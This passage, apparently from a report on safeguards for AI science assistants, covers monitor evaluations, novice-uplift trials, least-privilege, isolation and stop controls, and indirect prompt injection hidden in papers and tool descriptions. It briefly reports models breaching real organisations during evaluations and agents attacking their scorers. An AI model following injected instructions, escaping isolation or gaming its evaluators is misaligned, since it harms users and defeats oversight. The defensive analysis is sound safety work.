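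Swaminathan and colleagues found 80 tasks in which the SafeScientist monitor had approved every call even though the whole sequence was dangerous. Their reviewer caught 63 of these (79%). It did worst in information science, where it caught nine of 14, perhaps because a sequence that exposes private data looks different from one that produces a dangerous material. The evidence is limited because the developers tested their own system, used older models, and relied on GPT-4o to decide which sequences were dangerous. Every task in the benchmark also carries some risk, so the test does not measure how often the reviewer would block ordinary research.

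The extra checks made each run 37–44% longer, mostly because of additional calls to the language model. The added time would matter little for an assistant whose simulations take 12 hours.

A record of one project cannot reveal a plan that someone has split across several accounts or companies. Suppliers and laboratories that carry out physical work therefore need to screen requests themselves. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* warns that this may not be enough if users can send requests to unregulated equipment elsewhere.

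### How much language models help novices

How strict the screening should be depends partly on how much a language model adds to what people can already find online. The largest public laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found little benefit from using one. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a series of tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless type of virus. Half the participants could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, with their safety classifiers switched off.

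Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models often suggested the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

The trial did not rule out that the models helped. So few people finished that the true success rate with language models could be anywhere from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. A trial would need over 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling of the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. People with language models also got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

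Studies of work done on a computer have found larger effects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites one in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 1.70-fold improvement with Claude Sonnet 4 and a 2.53-fold improvement with Claude Opus 4 in a comparison of trials. These results may be more relevant to simulation assistants, which also work on a computer. But a better plan or analysis does not give a novice the practical skill to carry it out.

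Developers treat some newer models as a greater risk. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The warning about well-resourced actors is consistent with the trial, because they already have the skills and equipment that novices lack.

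Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices only had to write a plan. Reflection concluded that neither its own model nor Kimi K3 gave them material help. This conclusion is too strong, because the company also says the sample was small, the result was not statistically significant and one participant was an outlier. No published laboratory trial has tested novices with 2026 models, so developers cannot treat results from mid-2025 models as evidence that newer ones are safe.

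### Limiting what an assistant can do

An assistant given a harmless task can still cause damage if it misunderstands its instructions or takes a shortcut. An instruction not to delete files is weak protection, so making deletion impossible is safer.

The usual principle is *least privilege*, giving each part of a system only the access it needs. The assistant *CyberNeuro* applies this to brain-imaging data. Its agents can read the original images but not change them, and can use only approved tools. Before each action, ordinary code checks that every file path stays inside the chosen workspace. When the system tries to repair a failed run, the new command must pass the same checks.

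*CyberNeuro* also trained its language model to recognise when it should not use a tool. Before training, the model acted in every test case where it should have stopped or asked, and after training it acted in none of them. There were apparently only four such cases, so this result does not justify removing the permission checks.

*Isolation* limits the damage further by running the assistant's code in an environment without access to other computers or to passwords. But the isolation can be faulty. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, according to the Anadolu Agency. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems. Agents have also targeted the systems that score them, so those systems need protection too.

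Whoever sets up such an environment should therefore try to break out of it before putting an agent inside. *CyberNeuro* describes recording its system's network traffic and running the system on a disconnected computer. It presents the result as an observation about one release, not a guarantee, because a later update could open a new connection.

A *spending limit* caps how much money or computing time an assistant can waste. Suppose a simulation costs $24, and a faulty agent submits it every ten minutes for ten hours. Those 60 runs would cost $1,440. With a limit of $100, the system that manages the computing jobs would refuse the fifth run. The limit has to include the cost of queued jobs, because otherwise an agent could submit many before the first one finishes.

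People also need a stop control that the assistant cannot change. The control should run under a separate account. It has to stop the language model, cancel any running or queued jobs, and revoke the assistant's passwords.

| Control | What it should do | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Prevent changes to original data | Try to overwrite an input file from the agent's account |
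| Isolation | Block outside connections | Try to reach an outside computer from inside the environment |
| Spending limit | Refuse jobs beyond the budget | Submit a job that would exceed it |
| Stop control | End all work and withdraw access | Use it during a trial run with several jobs |

These limits also reduce the number of actions that a person has to approve, since many dangerous actions are no longer possible.

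### Instructions hidden in papers and tools

A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and it can confuse the two. A paper or data file might contain an instruction for AI systems to ignore the user and do something else. The user may never see it, for example if it is white text on a white page. If the model follows the instruction, this is an *indirect prompt injection*. A tool's description can have the same effect, because the model has to read it to learn how to use the tool.

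Developers can mark outside text as data and tell the model not to follow instructions in it, but the model may still follow them. A stronger design uses two models. The first reads the outside text but has no tools and can only fill in a form. Ordinary code checks the form and passes its values to the second model, which can use tools but never sees the original text.

For example, the form might ask for a rock's porosity and accept only a number between 0 and 1, so a command to send files to another computer would not fit. A malicious document could still make the reader enter 0.3 instead of 0.2, so someone has to compare important values with their source. The design works less well when the second model needs a summary in ordinary language, because the summary can carry a command.

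Monitoring helps too, but it misses many attacks. In one test, Swaminathan and colleagues added a malicious agent to a discussion between research agents. SafeScientist resisted its influence in 39% of cases without the shared record of risk and in 65% with it.

Limited permissions reduce the damage from these attacks. An assistant that has read a malicious file cannot send private data anywhere if it has no outside connection. A laboratory should be especially careful with an agent that reads unknown documents, has access to private data and can send messages. Removing any one of these abilities makes the data much harder to steal.

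Tools need a separate approval process, because a harmless tool can change after approval. A laboratory can store a digital fingerprint of each tool and its description, and require a new review if either changes. In *CyberNeuro*, a language model can draft a package for a new tool, but the package must pass several tests and receive human approval before an agent can use it.

### From simulations to physical experiments

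A failed simulation usually just wastes time and money, but a failed experiment can injure someone or permanently destroy a sample. The checks on simulation inputs are still useful in a laboratory, but it also needs protection that works when the software is wrong.

An *interlock* is a device that prevents a dangerous action whatever the software requests. For example, it can cut the power to a furnace while the door is open. Ordinary code can add limits on the settings, but it has to check them in combination. Suppose a sealed container can withstand 15 bar, and somebody fills it with gas at 10 bar and 20°C. Heating it to 300°C raises the pressure to about

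10 × 573 / 293 ≈ 19.6 bar

where 293 and 573 are the two temperatures in kelvins. The container could burst even if both 10 bar and 300°C are within the equipment's separate limits. A pressure-relief valve would protect it if the code missed this.

A laboratory can limit what an assistant can make by keeping certain chemicals out of the robot's reach and capping the amount of others. The cap should apply to the total used over time, because ten runs that use 5 g each consume 50 g. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) recommends such restrictions together with checks for incompatible chemicals, approval in stages and an independent emergency stop. The paper argues that safety cannot depend only on one language model approving another.

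Today's automated laboratories still need people when something goes wrong. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, robots make and test new materials overnight. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the work stops if a rack jams, a sample spills or a material runs out. A graduate student then receives an alert and can check the cameras from home. A remote alert is enough for a jammed rack, but a toxic leak would need automatic ventilation and trained staff nearby.

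At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, an AI system now chooses questions about brewer's yeast, recommends experiments and learns from the results. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, describes this closed loop, which uses a robot called Eve. Ross King, the study's senior author, says people remain essential for setting research priorities and ethical oversight. Brewer's yeast is one of the safer organisms to study, so the project provides little evidence about how to automate work with dangerous ones. Wik does not describe the interlocks or material limits.

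Physical experiments leave more time for review than simulations do. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, describes biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partly informative, and expects scientists to choose which ones to pursue. A ten-minute review adds about 0.2% to the length of a three-day experiment.

### Legal duties

The laws on dangerous materials apply whether a person or an AI system planned the work. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, including chemicals that are not on its schedules. A check like ChemCrow's can help a laboratory follow the law, but a project that passes may still be illegal. Work with controlled drugs or dangerous organisms usually requires a licence or official approval.

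Research on people or animals normally needs approval from an ethics committee. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* warns that an AI system might skip laboratory safety tests to save time and go straight to animal testing. It also predicts that these committees will receive many more proposals as AI systems write them.

The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university that builds a simulation assistant only for its own research would probably qualify. But the Act still covers a general-purpose assistant that the university buys, even if only researchers use it. The company that provides the underlying language model also keeps its duties, which for the most capable models include assessing and reducing serious risks.

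Another exemption covers research and testing on an AI system before its developer puts it on the market or into service, but not tests in real-world conditions. If the university later sells its assistant to oil companies for planning real injections, it can no longer rely on the research exemption.
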